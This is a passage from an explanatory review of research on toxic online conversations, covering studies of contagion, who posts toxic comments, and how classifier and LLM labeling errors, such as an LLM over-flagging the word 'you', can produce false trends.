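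Toxicity also rose when comments arrived fastest. In political threads on Voat, the median share of toxic comments was 15% before the busiest period and about 20% during and after it. Approval from other users doesn't seem to explain the toxicity, since among comments with toxicity scores above 0.6, those with higher scores did not get more likes.

The study defines a thread as a chronological series of comments, ignoring who replied to whom. The study can therefore show that heated threads are long and politically mixed, but not whether the abuse is between opponents, between allies, or from one visitor to everyone else.

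### Strangers and friends on Twitter

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) examines the reply structure of 1.18 million Twitter conversations containing 58.5 million tweets. The conversations began with tweets by or mentioning five American news outlets, or candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers also recorded which participants followed one another.

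They had people label 3,000 tweets and chose a Perspective score of 0.531 as the threshold because it balanced precision against the true positive rate on a fifth of those tweets. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 led to the same patterns.

The analysis covered about 17 million pairs of parent and reply, excluding direct replies to the opening tweet and people's replies to themselves. In the news conversations, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, compared with 18% of replies to non-toxic ones. In the election conversations, the figures were 27% and 16%. Replies to toxic tweets were about 65% more likely to be toxic, but most were not. Most toxic replies were probably to non-toxic tweets. If a fifth of parent tweets are toxic, then at the rates for the news conversations, about 70% of toxic replies are to non-toxic tweets.

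The relationship between the two people mattered as well. The table gives the share of replies that were toxic in the news conversations.

| Relationship | After a toxic tweet | After a non-toxic tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither follows the other | 30% | 18% |
| At least one follows the other | 22–24% | 10–16% |
| Both follow one account in common | 31.5% | 19.1% |
| Both follow 100 accounts in common | 20.6% | 13.4% |

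Saveski and colleagues suggest that people behave better when mutual acquaintances may be watching. Alternatively, people who follow the same accounts may tend to agree with each other and so have less to fight about. People with many more followers than the person replying also tended to get more toxic replies, particularly when their own tweets had not been toxic.

The finding mentioned earlier, that toxic conversations tend to grow larger and deeper, is hard to interpret because large trees of replies also tend to be wide and deep. The researchers therefore also measured how far apart the tweets were, counting the reply steps between every pair of tweets i and j and taking the average:

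w = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of tweets and dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between two of them. For six tweets in a chain, w is 2.33. For six in a star it is 1.67, since any two replies are two steps apart. Among trees of similar size, a higher w generally went with less toxicity, especially in large conversations. Long exchanges between people who kept answering each other were therefore less toxic, on average, than equally large conversations made up mostly of direct replies to the original tweet, although looking only at depth would have suggested the opposite.

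The shape of a conversation and the ties between its participants add information that toxicity scores lack. Saveski and colleagues used the first ten replies to predict whether the rest of a conversation would be more toxic than is usual for conversations with the same number of toxic tweets at that point. In the news conversations, predictions from structure alone were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were significantly more accurate than predictions from the toxicity scores of the same replies.

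### Who writes the toxic comments

In the Twitter data, most toxic tweets came from people who had posted a low or moderate number of them, so banning a few of the worst offenders probably wouldn't solve much of the platform's problem. More than half of the users posted no toxic tweets, but those who did were numerous. The most active users had a smaller share of toxic tweets than people who posted only occasionally.

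Avalle and colleagues similarly found that extremely toxic users, for whom a very large share of comments are toxic, made up only between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 users across their eight platforms. Most active users had written at least one toxic comment, but a single such comment is weak evidence against someone who has written hundreds, because each was a chance for them to lose their temper or for the classifier to mislabel a harmless joke.

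The relationship between how active users are and how toxic they are varies between platforms. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, analysed nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. On Reddit the most active users were the most toxic as a group, and on Wikipedia the least active were. A newcomer who vandalises an article and leaves is a different problem from a regular who repeatedly makes a forum unpleasant. Before 2013, people on both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, and afterwards they tended to become more so.

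*The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues, 2021) found that frequent Facebook commenters were more interested in politics and had more polarised opinions than people who commented less. They also used more toxic language when asked in a survey to comment on articles. Comments on news outlets' Facebook pages were much more toxic than those a representative sample of the public wrote about the same articles. A reader who judges public opinion by the comment section will therefore overestimate how angry the public is.

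Hartmann and colleagues count this among the studies that used the toxicity score to answer a question about a different concept without acknowledging the mismatch. Their criticism applies more to the label for the behaviour than to the comparison, because the same tool scored both groups of comments.

### Does toxicity drive people away?

Avalle and colleagues tested the part of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity about people leaving a discussion. They measured participation, the number of different people in a stretch of a thread divided by the number of comments, so ten comments by four people give 0.4. Participation fell as threads went on, as a small group of persistent people wrote a growing share of the comments. But it fell at about the same rate in the most toxic threads as in the others.

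This evidence is weaker than it looks, because participation stays the same if five people leave in disgust and five others arrive to enjoy the fight. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not observe people who only read, so someone who sees three insults and decides not to comment does not appear in the data.

The field experiment mentioned earlier, which hid toxic posts, provides a more direct test. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in the United States to install a browser extension, without telling them that it concerned toxicity. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks for about half of them, chosen at random. It counted anything that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained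 on Jigsaw's labelled comments, as toxic. This removed about 7% of what these people would have seen and cut the average toxicity on their screens by 73%.

If toxicity drives people away, they should have stayed longer once it was gone, but their use of the sites fell.

| Daily change after hiding toxic content | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active minutes | −1.3 | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.6 |
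| Visits to a post's comments | −0.6 | −0.6 | Not measured |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 | −0.6 (marginal) | Not measured |

Time spent on Facebook fell by about 9% of the average. People spent much of the time they saved on other social media, as their use of 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing rose by 1.8 minutes a day.

Curiosity may explain part of this. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments. But people can be curious about a fight without enjoying it. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read posts like a hateful one than posts like a neutral one, but there was no such difference for posts like one that was profane but not hateful.

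The overall drop in engagement is less certain than the individual figures suggest. It was significant by the researchers' main method, but only marginally so when they allowed more cautiously for repeated measurements of the same people. The experiment also couldn't include people whom abuse had already driven off these sites, and heavy users who answer an advertisement on Twitter may tolerate more abuse than most people. The experiment therefore disproves the claim that toxic content repels users in general, but it doesn't rule out that toxic content repels the people it targets.

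*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt worse when toxic posts were hidden. If they had felt better while wasting less time, engagement might have been a bad guide to their interests. In a six-week experiment with 664 people, the researchers hid posts on Facebook, X and Reddit that Perspective scored above 0.33. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding a similar number of random non-toxic posts had no such effect on symptoms. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than celebrities and institutions, which suggests that the filter also cut them off from what people around them were arguing about.

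### Contagion, company or topic

Toxic replies tend to follow toxic comments, and there are at least three possible reasons. The first comment may provoke or encourage the reply, which researchers call contagion. Hostile people may gather in the same places, so both comments come from people who would have been rude anywhere. Or a divisive topic may make many people rude independently of one another.

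Comment scores can't distinguish these explanations, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that no comment ever influences another. Half of all replies appear in threads on mild topics, where each comment has a 6% chance of being toxic, and half in threads on divisive topics, where the chance is 35%. A toxic parent is then much more likely to belong to a divisive thread, where its reply is also more likely to be toxic:

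chance of a toxic reply to a toxic parent = (0.06² + 0.35²) / (0.06 + 0.35) ≈ 31%

The same calculation for non-toxic parent comments gives 18%. Both rates almost exactly match those that Saveski and colleagues found in the news conversations, even though the calculation includes no contagion. The result is the same if the two kinds of thread differ in who comments instead of in what they discuss.

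Saveski and colleagues found that people who had posted at least one toxic tweet were somewhat more likely than expected by chance to follow others who had, though the most toxic users showed no special preference for following one another. The researchers did not try to determine whether people who posted toxic tweets had sought each other out or influenced each other.

A platform's ranking algorithm can also bring hostile people together. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the usual feed with randomly chosen posts in an experiment on 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite the study as evidence that ranking algorithms increase both engagement and exposure to uncivil posts. If a site shows an argument to more people because it is already attracting comments, toxic threads will grow longer even if toxicity doesn't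 spread from one comment to the next.

Random assignment can separate contagion from these other causes. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, paid 667 people to take a five-minute quiz and then discuss an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Some got an easy quiz, and others got one so hard that they averaged fewer than two right answers out of 15. The hard quiz put people in a measurably worse mood. The first three comments under the article were either ordinary or trolling, which included personal attacks, swearing and deliberately irrelevant remarks. The researchers assigned participants to the four combinations of quiz and comments in rotation, which is close to random assignment as long as participants can't choose their place in the order.

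Two people who didn't know which group a comment came from then judged whether it was trolling.

| First three comments | Trolling after the easy quiz | Trolling after the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 49% |
| Trolling | 47% | 68% |

Everybody read the same article, and hostile people were as likely to land in one group as in another, so neither the topic nor a concentration of hostile people can explain the differences. That leaves the quiz and the earlier comments. Bad mood raised the odds of trolling by 89%, and trolling by others raised them by 68%. Given effects this large, many ordinary people must have been susceptible.

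These effects may differ in size on a real site. Participants had to post at least one comment to be paid, whereas most people who read an annoying article write nothing. Even in the calmest group, 35% of the comments were trolling, while users flagged 3.5% of comments as abusive on CNN's website, the source of the study's other data.

That second part of the study had no random assignment, so Cheng and colleagues first matched CNN discussions by topic, day of the week and number of comments. When the opening comment had been flagged, 3.1% of later comments by other people were flagged, compared with 1.7% otherwise. But one article on a topic can be more inflammatory than another, so they also compared branches of the discussion under the same article, where the figures were 9.6% and 5.9%. This rules out differences between articles, but people still chose which branch to join, and those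 who enjoy a fight may have gone where one had started.

Bad behaviour also carried over from one discussion to the next. Among users with no earlier flags, those who had a comment flagged were about twice as likely as others from the same discussion to have their next comment elsewhere flagged too (4.6% compared with 2.1%). Taking part in a branch where someone else's comment was flagged made a smaller difference (2.2% compared with 1.7%). The researchers interpret this as lingering bad mood. The effect faded as people waited longer before posting again, though the researchers acknowledge that patient people may also wait longer.

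Cheng and colleagues argue that trolling depends more on the situation than on the person. The preceding comments in a discussion predicted whether a comment would be flagged (AUC 0.74) better than the user's whole record of earlier flags did (AUC 0.66). This comparison isn't conclusive, because a flagged comment just above a user's own could just as easily be a sign of a hostile crowd as a cause of hostility. The experiment is much better evidence that the situation matters, though it can't show how much of the trolling on CNN came from the situation and how much from the person.

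In the experiment that hid toxic content on real platforms, people who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. The average toxicity of their posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no clear change on YouTube. This result held up under the more cautious statistical method. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe it as the first causal evidence from the field of toxicity being contagious. Kim, Guess and colleagues had already shown in a survey experiment that reading toxic comments makes people write more toxic ones.

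Contagion in this sense could still have two explanations. People might pick up a hostile tone from what they read and use it on everyone, or they might be retaliating against insults, and have fewer to answer once the extension hides them. Someone who swears only at people who swear at him would swear less while the extension was on, then start again when it was switched off. Comparing people's unprompted posts with their replies would help distinguish imitation from retaliation.

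Contagion is also unlikely to explain all of the toxicity. People's own toxicity fell by about a quarter when the toxicity on their screens fell by almost three quarters. They still saw unfiltered posts on their phones, which would have weakened the effect, but some of the remaining toxicity must have come from the people themselves or from what they were arguing about.

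## Checking whether scoring errors produced the finding

A pattern in toxicity scores can come from the scoring tool instead of the conversations. The tool may measure something other than what the researcher is studying, or it may make more mistakes in some years, groups or parts of a thread than in others.

### Toxicity and political incivility

In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) used Perspective to score 1.3 million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2009 and 2019. The average score rose from 11.8 to 14.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, which they report as a 23% rise in incivility. They define incivility as impolite language that people typically find rude or disrespectful, and they treat Perspective's toxicity score as a measure of it.

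The researchers tested this result in several ways. Human ratings of incivility correlated with the scores at 0.63, so the scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in the ratings. Three other tools, which look for hate speech, uncivil words and swear words, generally showed a rise too. Perspective's scores for speeches in Congress didn't rise between 1995 and 2020, so the tool doesn't simply give higher scores to whatever politicians have said recently. The researchers could collect at most 3,240 tweets per account, so they lacked the older tweets of the busiest politicians, who were also slightly less civil than the rest. To account for this, they adjusted for differences between politicians, which reduced the estimated rise from 0.33 to 0.23 points a year.

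Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), whose results Hartmann and colleagues report, compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgements of political incivility. The best F1 they could get at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is calculated as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate) = 2C / (2C + W + M)

Here C is the number of correct flags, W the number of wrong flags and M the number of uncivil tweets missed. An F1 of 0.33 means four mistakes for every correct flag. If coders found 100 uncivil tweets, Perspective might catch 40 of them, miss 60 and wrongly flag 100 civil ones.

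F1 also depends on how common incivility is. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, which gives an F1 of 0.33 if 20% of the tweets are uncivil and 0.10 if 5% are. A best F1 of 0.33 would therefore be no better than flagging every tweet in the first case. In the second, it would mean that the scores contain some information about incivility, but not enough to identify uncivil tweets reliably.

This result casts doubt on the rise that Frimer and colleagues found but doesn't refute it. They averaged scores instead of sorting tweets into civil and uncivil. An average can follow a real trend even if the score is wrong about many individual tweets, as long as the mistakes don't become more or less common over time. The coders may also have used a different definition of incivility. But if much of what raises a score isn't incivility, the finding needs evidence that the effect of those other features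 stayed the same from 2009 to 2019. A single correlation or F1 for a whole collection can't show that.

Hartmann and colleagues criticise the study for not acknowledging a mismatch between toxicity and incivility. This is a little harsh, since Frimer and colleagues defined incivility in terms close to Jigsaw's and checked the scores against human ratings. Other researchers have checked less. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), a study of US legislators, quotes Perspective's definition of toxicity and calls it reasonable to assume that a toxicity classifier can detect political incivility. It counted posts that Detoxify, the open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, scored above 0.82, a threshold the researchers chose by labelling posts themselves. By this measure, 47% of Democratic legislators and 33% of Republicans had posted something uncivil on Twitter. This difference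 is reliable only if Detoxify makes similar mistakes about both parties.

### Sarcasm and trigger words on the news

An experiment with television news shows how a mismatch can reverse a ranking. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied February 2019 transcripts of Hannity on Fox News, The Rachel Maddow Show on MSNBC, and PBS NewsHour. One person read each transcript and marked the uncivil turns (stretches of speech by one person). Two others then rated passages of about 200 words on four scales, such as friendly to hostile, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 (most civil) to 10 (least civil).

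| | Fox | MSNBC | PBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil turns per programme, human reader | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Turns per programme scoring 0.5 or more, Perspective | 6.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Average rating of passages, people (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Average score of passages, Perspective (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Human raters and Perspective both ranked Fox as the least civil, but Perspective wrongly ranked PBS as less civil than MSNBC. It did not detect MSNBC's sarcasm. In one passage, the presenter mocked the president for proposing Fourth of July fireworks in Washington as if the idea were new, and suggested that he would next claim to have invented rap music. Raters scored the passage 7.6 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective scored it 0.10. PBS broadcast interviews in which guests used rude words for good reason. For example, a teacher whose school had suffered a shooting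 said that arming teachers was "the stupidest thing that I have ever heard in my life".

The scores and ratings of the passages correlated at only 0.51. Passage length may explain some of the disagreement. If Perspective's 501-character limit already applied, the tool scored less than half of what the raters read. That can't explain the results for single turns, which were much shorter and gave the same wrong order. Hede and colleagues chose many passages because they contained notably civil or uncivil remarks, so the averages don't describe the programmes as a whole. But the comparison between the ratings and Perspective's scores is fair because both covered the same passages.

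Perspective's scores hardly changed with incivility below a human rating of about six. This complicates studies that average scores, because most political speech is in that range. The average congressional tweet scored between 11 and 15 out of 100.

Ordinary political words can also raise scores in this low range. Hede and colleagues took 2,671 words from the programmes and put each into five sentences, such as "They whispered [word] to themselves". They found 325 inoffensive words that raised the sentences' average score by at least 0.02 without taking any sentence to 0.5. The list includes "Trump", "Republicans", "Democrats", "voters", "you" and "your".

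On the scale that Frimer and colleagues used, 0.02 is two points, and the whole rise they found was 2.7 points. A single word affects the score of a long tweet less than that of a five-word sentence, and many tweets contain none of these words. But members of Congress wrote about Trump far more often in 2019 than in 2009, and Frimer and colleagues found that tweets about him or addressed to him explained only part of the rise. Some of that part may reflect the effect of his name on the score rather than how rudely people wrote about him.

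One remedy is to measure incivility directly as well. In a study of congressional tweets from 2017 to 2022, Motte supplemented Perspective's scores with labels from a large language model, prompted with a definition of uncivil political speech that excluded respectful criticism. A prompt like this lets researchers choose what to measure, but they still need to check the model's labels for errors.

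### How errors create a pattern

A mistaken label does the most damage if the mistakes are more common in one of the places that the researcher compares. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, worked out how much of a reported pattern comes from such mistakes. Their formula applies to any pattern that is a weighted sum of the comments' labels. The change in toxicity with reply depth is one example:

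L(Z) = Σ wᵢZᵢ, where wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

Zᵢ is 1 if human raters call comment i toxic and 0 if they don't, xᵢ is the comment's reply depth, and x̄ is the average depth. The weight wᵢ is positive for comments deeper than average and negative for shallower ones, and the weights sum to zero. L(Z) is then the slope of a straight line fitted to the human labels, which estimates how much the toxic share changes with each level of depth.

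Now let Yᵢ be 1 if a labeler, meaning a classifier or a language model, flags the comment and 0 if it doesn't. L(Y) is the slope that a researcher would report from those flags. TPR and FPR are the labeler's true and false positive rates over the whole collection. The difference between the reported slope and the human one is

L(Y) − L(Z) = (TPR − FPR − 1) × L(Z) + F + T

F = Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − FPR), summed over the comments that humans call non-toxic

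T = Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − TPR), summed over the comments that humans call toxic

F is the contribution of structured false positives, which are wrong flags that become more or less common with depth. T is the corresponding contribution from correct flags. If the labeler is equally accurate at every depth, F and T are zero apart from chance, and the reported slope equals the first term, the human slope multiplied by TPR − FPR. For example, a labeler that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 8% of the others would turn a true rise of 1 point per level into 0.72 points. This would understate the rise, but only F and T can create a rise where there is none or turn a rise into a fall.

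Yue and Vance give an example in which toxicity doesn't change with depth at all. At every depth from 0 to 6, 10% of comments are toxic and the labeler catches 80% of those. It wrongly flags 5% of non-toxic comments at the start of a thread, and one point more at each level. Out of 1,000 comments at each depth, the results are:

| Reply depth | Toxic | Correct flags | Wrong flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
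| 0 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 72 | 152 |
| 6 | 100 | 80 | 99 | 179 |

The flagged share rises from 12.5% to 17.9% over six levels, or 0.9 points per level. L(Z) and T are both zero, so the whole rise is F. A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that conversations become more toxic as replies go deeper.

The same formula works for comparing years, where x is the year, or two groups, where x is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. In a comparison of German and English forums, F would be large because Perspective gives German higher scores. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that a moderator using Perspective would act on four times as many tweets in German as in their English translations.

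### An LLM labeler that overreacts to "you"

Researchers who lose access to Perspective may turn to an LLM labeler, which is a large language model prompted to label comments in place of human raters or a purpose-built classifier. Yue and Vance tested this approach on 1.25 million news comments from the Civil Comments collection, in about 271,000 threads. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic language model, the same question the raters had answered. They used Detoxify in place of Perspective because Perspective was no longer accepting new users.

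| Labeler | Comments flagged | Change per level of reply depth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 7.6% | −0.12 |
| Claude Haiku | 22% | +0.93 |
| Detoxify, threshold 0.6 | 3.8% | −0.04 |
| Detoxify, flagging as many comments as the raters | 7.6% | +0.01 |

Between the first comment and the fifth level of replies, toxicity rises by more than 4.6 points according to Haiku's labels but falls by 0.6 according to the raters. Haiku's slope is 1.05 points too high. About 0.95 of that comes from structured false positives, and about 0.06 comes from the first term of the formula, because Haiku's errors shrink the small fall that the raters found.

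Most of these false positives involve the word "you". Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word (such as "you" or "your") and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10%.

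Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often because people are talking to each other. Second-person words appeared in 23% of non-toxic comments that began a thread and 61% of those at least six levels down. The false rise disappeared when Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of these words.

That comparison doesn't prove that the word itself is responsible, since people also say "you" when they disagree or ask pointed questions. To test this, the researchers replaced every "you" with "they" or "them" in a sample of about 61,000 comments, made similar changes to related words, and had Haiku label the comments again. This removed two thirds of the error in the slope. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless comments had the opposite effect, raising the flagged share from 9.8% to 14.6% among replies at least two levels deep.

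Human raters did not judge the edited comments, and an edit can change how rude a comment is. For example, "you are an idiot" insults the reader, while "they are an idiot" may be gossip. This matters less for the many comments that were harmless before the edit.

Yue and Vance changed Haiku's prompt in ways that should have reduced the error in the slope, but the error grew. It grew by 0.26 points when they told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and by 0.83 when they let it reason at length before answering.

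The problem affects more than one model and site, but its size varies. Scoring a 5% sample with Claude Sonnet 5.5, also from Anthropic, gave a rise of 1.24 points per level. Five smaller open models also flagged "you" too often. When they flagged as many comments as the raters did, four of them overstated the slope by about 0.2 points, and the fifth, Gemma, had no clear error. Haiku also flagged non-toxic comments containing "you" more often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, by 3 to 8 points when given a question suited to each collection. On most of these sites, other errors outweighed the effect on the slope. The only commercial language models in the study were Claude models.

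### Could the raters have been wrong?

The raters had seen each comment alone, so they may have missed insults that depend on the conversation. They also missed at least one insult that is clear without any context. The comments that Haiku flagged and no rater called toxic include "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which most readers would probably call toxic.

But occasional misses can explain the rise only if raters missed more insults deeper in threads, and there is some evidence that they did. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, the share that the sites had rejected rose by 0.25 points per level, and the share in which at least one rater saw an attack on someone's identity rose by 0.12 points. Haiku's false positives rose by 1.02 points. Some of that rise may therefore reflect real hostility, but most of it probably doesn't.

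Yue and Vance also used 9,903 replies from the news study described earlier, in which new raters could see the parent comment. Those ratings showed toxicity falling by 0.13 points per level (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.01). Haiku's labels showed it rising by 1.92 points per level when Haiku could also see the parent. The raters called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, or about 120, so their slope depends on few comments, but the whole interval is still far below Haiku's figure.

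Showing Haiku the parent comment increased the error in its slope across all replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Changing the pronouns in both parent and reply then removed only a quarter of the error, so the word "you" explains a smaller share of it when the parent is visible. Much of the remaining error was in exchanges where both people addressed each other. Haiku may be scoring signs of an argument as toxicity. Direct address did precede personal attacks in the Wikipedia study, but the comments that came before an attack were not necessarily attacks themselves.

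### What this means for findings based on Perspective

Detoxify also flagged comments more often when they contained "you". Its false positive rate rose from 2.6% for comments without a second-person word to 8.4% for those with four or more. The rate more than tripled, but the number of wrong flags was still small, so the increase had little effect on the slope. Detoxify's errors were 0.08 and 0.13 points per level in the two versions shown above, compared with 1.05 for Haiku.

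Avalle and colleagues found with Perspective that longer threads are more toxic. The human labels also showed a small increase, of 0.15 points each time a thread's length doubled. Detoxify gave an increase of 0.06 or 0.22 points, depending on the threshold, and Haiku gave 1.93. The direction of the finding therefore seems reliable, at least for these news comments, but a study that used Haiku would greatly exaggerate the size of the increase. Detoxify is also only a stand-in for Perspective, which produced the published scores.

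### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers usually check a classifier by reporting how often it agrees with human labels. One common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. In the invented example, where the labeler's output showed a rise that didn't exist, kappa would be 0.58, which many researchers would consider acceptable.

Even a much higher kappa would not rule out a false finding, because kappa depends on how many flags are correct and how many are wrong, not on where they are. Two labelers who each make 1,000 wrong flags in the same collection can have identical kappas even if one spreads them evenly and the other puts them all in the deepest replies. Yue and Vance calculated that a labeler with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many news comments as the raters did, could report any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.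 The ends of that range are extreme cases, since no real labeler would place every error where it would distort the slope most.

Better agreement usually meant smaller errors, and no labeler with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a pattern. Every language model tested on the news comments had a kappa of 0.33 or less, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater, so an ordinary agreement check would have given some warning. But agreement was a poor guide for choosing between the models. When all seven models flagged about as many comments as the raters did, the two Claude models agreed with the raters best but distorted the slope most. Adding eight labelled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made its slope less accurate.

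A standard correction for imperfect labels can also make the estimate worse. It divides the reported slope by TPR − FPR, which undoes the shrinking caused by errors that are equally common everywhere but also enlarges F and T. Haiku caught about 65% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others, so the correction divides its slope by 0.46 and turns a false rise of 0.93 points into one of about 2 points.

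### How to check a result

The check should begin with a random sample of comments that people label by hand without seeing the scores. The labellers need a definition of the construct being studied, and should see the parent comment if the construct depends on it. Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) describe a typical check of Perspective in *Appendix H*. Two people labelled 100 randomly chosen TikTok videos and settled their disagreements by discussion. A sample of this size can show that a tool fails badly, but not much more. If eight of the 100 videos were toxic and the tool caught six, its true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%.

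The next step is to calculate the error rates separately for each depth, group or year that the study compares. This takes more labels than an overall check. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% at the start of threads and 11% deep within them. That difference could easily be chance with 50 non-toxic comments from each place, but it would be clear with 500. A random sample of all comments may contain few deep replies, so it is better to draw a separate random sample at each depth.

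A simple check is to recalculate the finding using only comments that people judged non-toxic. If the tool's flags still rise with depth among these comments, its false positives are contributing to the finding. Yue and Vance call this a placebo statistic, by analogy with a treatment that should have no effect. For Haiku, the rise was 1.02 points per level, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater. The human comparison is useful because comments that a majority considers harmless can still include borderline ones, which may be more common in some places than others.

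Researchers should also repeat the analysis at several thresholds. Yue and Vance used two classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP, to estimate how much toxicity rises when an article's comment section doubles in size. At their usual thresholds, Detoxify flagged 3.8% of comments and gave an estimate of 0.15 points, while IMSYPP flagged 37% and gave 1.58. Almost all of this tenfold difference came from the thresholds. When each classifier flagged as many comments as the human raters did, the estimates were 0.32 for Detoxify and 0.34 for IMSYPP, compared with 0.32 from the human ratings.

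However, a finding can hold at every threshold and still be false. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, its ratings overstated the slope whether the researchers flagged the top 2% of comments or the top 30%. Shuffling the labels among comments, as Avalle and colleagues did, can show that the flags are related to thread length, but not that they are correct. The rise with thread length passed this test under both the human labels and Haiku's, although it was almost 13 times as large under Haiku's.

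### Correcting the estimate

A researcher can also use the hand-labelled sample to correct the result. Suppose a classifier flags 8% of politicians' tweets as uncivil in one year and 12% ten years later. The researcher takes 1,000 random tweets from each year and has people label them.

| In each sample of 1,000 | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 80 | 120 |
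| Uncivil according to people | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong flags | 28 | 64 |
| Uncivil tweets missed | 8 | 9 |
| Corrected share of uncivil tweets | 6.0% | 6.5% |

The classifier overstates incivility by 2 points in the first year and 5.5 points in the last, so the researcher subtracts those amounts. The rise shrinks from 4 points to 0.5, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points either way. The data are consistent with a small rise or a small fall, but not with the original 4 points. The classifier's F1 in the first year is 0.74, compared with 0.33 for Perspective on congressional tweets. It still produced a false trend because its false positive rate more than doubled.

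The hand labels alone would have given a margin of error of 2.1 points, almost the same as with the classifier. A classifier makes the estimate more precise only if it agrees closely with people. The researcher could gain more precision by choosing carefully which comments to label.

Yue and Vance built a method for this, called Threadsafe. It starts with a small hand-labelled sample and uses it to predict the probability pᵢ that raters would call each comment toxic, from several classifiers' scores and the comment's place in the conversation. It then chooses more comments to label, favouring those that carry a large weight in the pattern and those whose labels are hard to predict. For the slope on depth, this means more comments that are unusually deep or shallow. The estimate is

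Σ wᵢpᵢ over all comments + Σ wᵢ(Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ over the labelled comments

Here πᵢ is the known probability of choosing comment i for labelling. A labelled comment that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts 50 times, to represent similar comments that nobody labelled. Errors in the predictions may make the first sum wrong, but the second sum corrects it on average, however bad the predictions are.

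In simulations on the news comments, the typical margin of error for the slope was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were therefore usually enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 weren't enough to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no change. Yue and Vance used the same collections to choose some of the method's settings, though the method did as well with four classifiers they hadn't used to choose those settings.

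Contagion takes more work to measure because people have to label both the parent and the reply. Detecting a labeler's error in this pattern took at least 8,000 labels in most cases, and sometimes 16,000 weren't enough. Measured contagion also depends on the number of raters per comment. On the news comments, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when the label was the majority view of all the raters, but only 1.63 times as likely when it came from one rater. A single rater makes more random mistakes, which weaken the measured association. A study with one label per comment will therefore report weaker contagion than one with five, even on the same conversations.

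Hand labels can correct for differences between a tool's scores and the raters' judgements, but not for errors in those judgements. If raters can't see the parent comment, the corrected estimate will also leave out the veiled insults they miss. If they are given Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, the estimate won't measure political incivility, however many comments they label.

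## Keeping results comparable when the scoring tool changes or closes

A researcher who scored a forum's comments with Perspective in 2020 and again in 2023 may have used two different models without knowing it. Jigsaw retrained the model but never gave its versions public numbers. It announced some updates on a mailing list, said it could not announce them all, and gave users no way to return to an earlier model. The request date is therefore the best clue to which model produced a score.

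### The same sentences, scored again

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the roughly 100,000 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, which the dataset's makers had scored with Perspective by September 2020. In the new scores, from February 2023, the number of openings above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% decrease, though its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

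| Sentence opening | 2020 score | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|
| "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" | 0.87 | 0.01 |
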